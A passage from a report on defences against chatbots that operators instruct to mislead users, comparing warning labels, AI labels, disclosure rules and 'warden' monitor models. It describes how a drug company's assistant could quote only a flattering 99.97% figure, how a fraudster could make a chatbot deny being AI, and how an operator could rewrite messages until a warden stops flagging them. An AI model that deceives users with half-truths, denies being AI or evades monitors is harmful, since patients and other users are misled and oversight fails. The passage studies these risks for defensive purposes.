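A language model with access to reliable sources could attempt all five steps, and a warden's instructions could include them, but Wachowiak and colleagues did not test this. An experiment could test it by giving some patients only the 99.97% claim and others the same claim with the checker's note, and asking both groups how many extra cases the drug causes. It should also include fair statements, to count how often the checker raises a false alarm.

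### Who would install these safeguards

A safeguard that depends on the operator works only if the operator wants it or the law can force it.

| Safeguard | Effect on lies | Effect on half-truths | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Makes people warier | Makes people warier | Schools, browsers, phone makers |
| AI label | Exposes only a false claim to be human | None | Mainly the operator or developer |
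| Disclosure of goal and instructions | Makes people warier | Makes people warier | The operator, or a developer that can see the system prompt |
| Warden | Flags suspicious claims | Little, unless it looks for missing facts | The user, an employer, a browser or phone maker |
| Claim-by-claim check | Catches checkable ones | None | Anyone who can read the conversation |
| Missing-context check | Catches some | Supplies the missing fact | Anyone who can read the conversation and has independent evidence |

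A fraudster would not label a chatbot as AI or publish its instructions, and could use the single sentence from RealityTest to suppress an honest answer about whether it is AI. Developers could train their models to admit to being AI whatever the operator says, but someone who runs an open model on their own computers could retrain it not to.

A company with a reputation to protect would be more likely to comply, but its disclosure might still be misleading. The drug company could disclose that its assistant "helps patients make informed choices about treatment" and leave out the instruction to quote only the 99.97% figure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this risk and argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit. They suggest as a model the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but don't cover chatbots.

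Safeguards on the user's side work better against hostile operators because they don't need the operator's consent. Their main drawback is the loss of privacy, since a warden has to read everything the user discusses, including medical and financial matters. Running a small model on the user's own device would reduce this loss, and the good results for weak wardens suggest that a small model might be enough. However, an operator could obtain the same warden and rewrite messages until it no longer flagged them, for example by using calm half-truths.

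Correcting people afterwards, as in the conspiracy experiments, and giving them feedback on an adviser's record also require someone outside the conversation who knows the truth. In a private chat about a medicine, there is usually no such person.

One way users can protect themselves is to ask a different company's chatbot for the strongest facts on the other side. As in the hundred-fact example, an opposing speaker can help even a reader who takes every fact at face value. A patient who asked about the drug this way might well learn the 99.99% figure. But someone who has read that 99.97% of the drug's users are unaffected may see no reason to ask.
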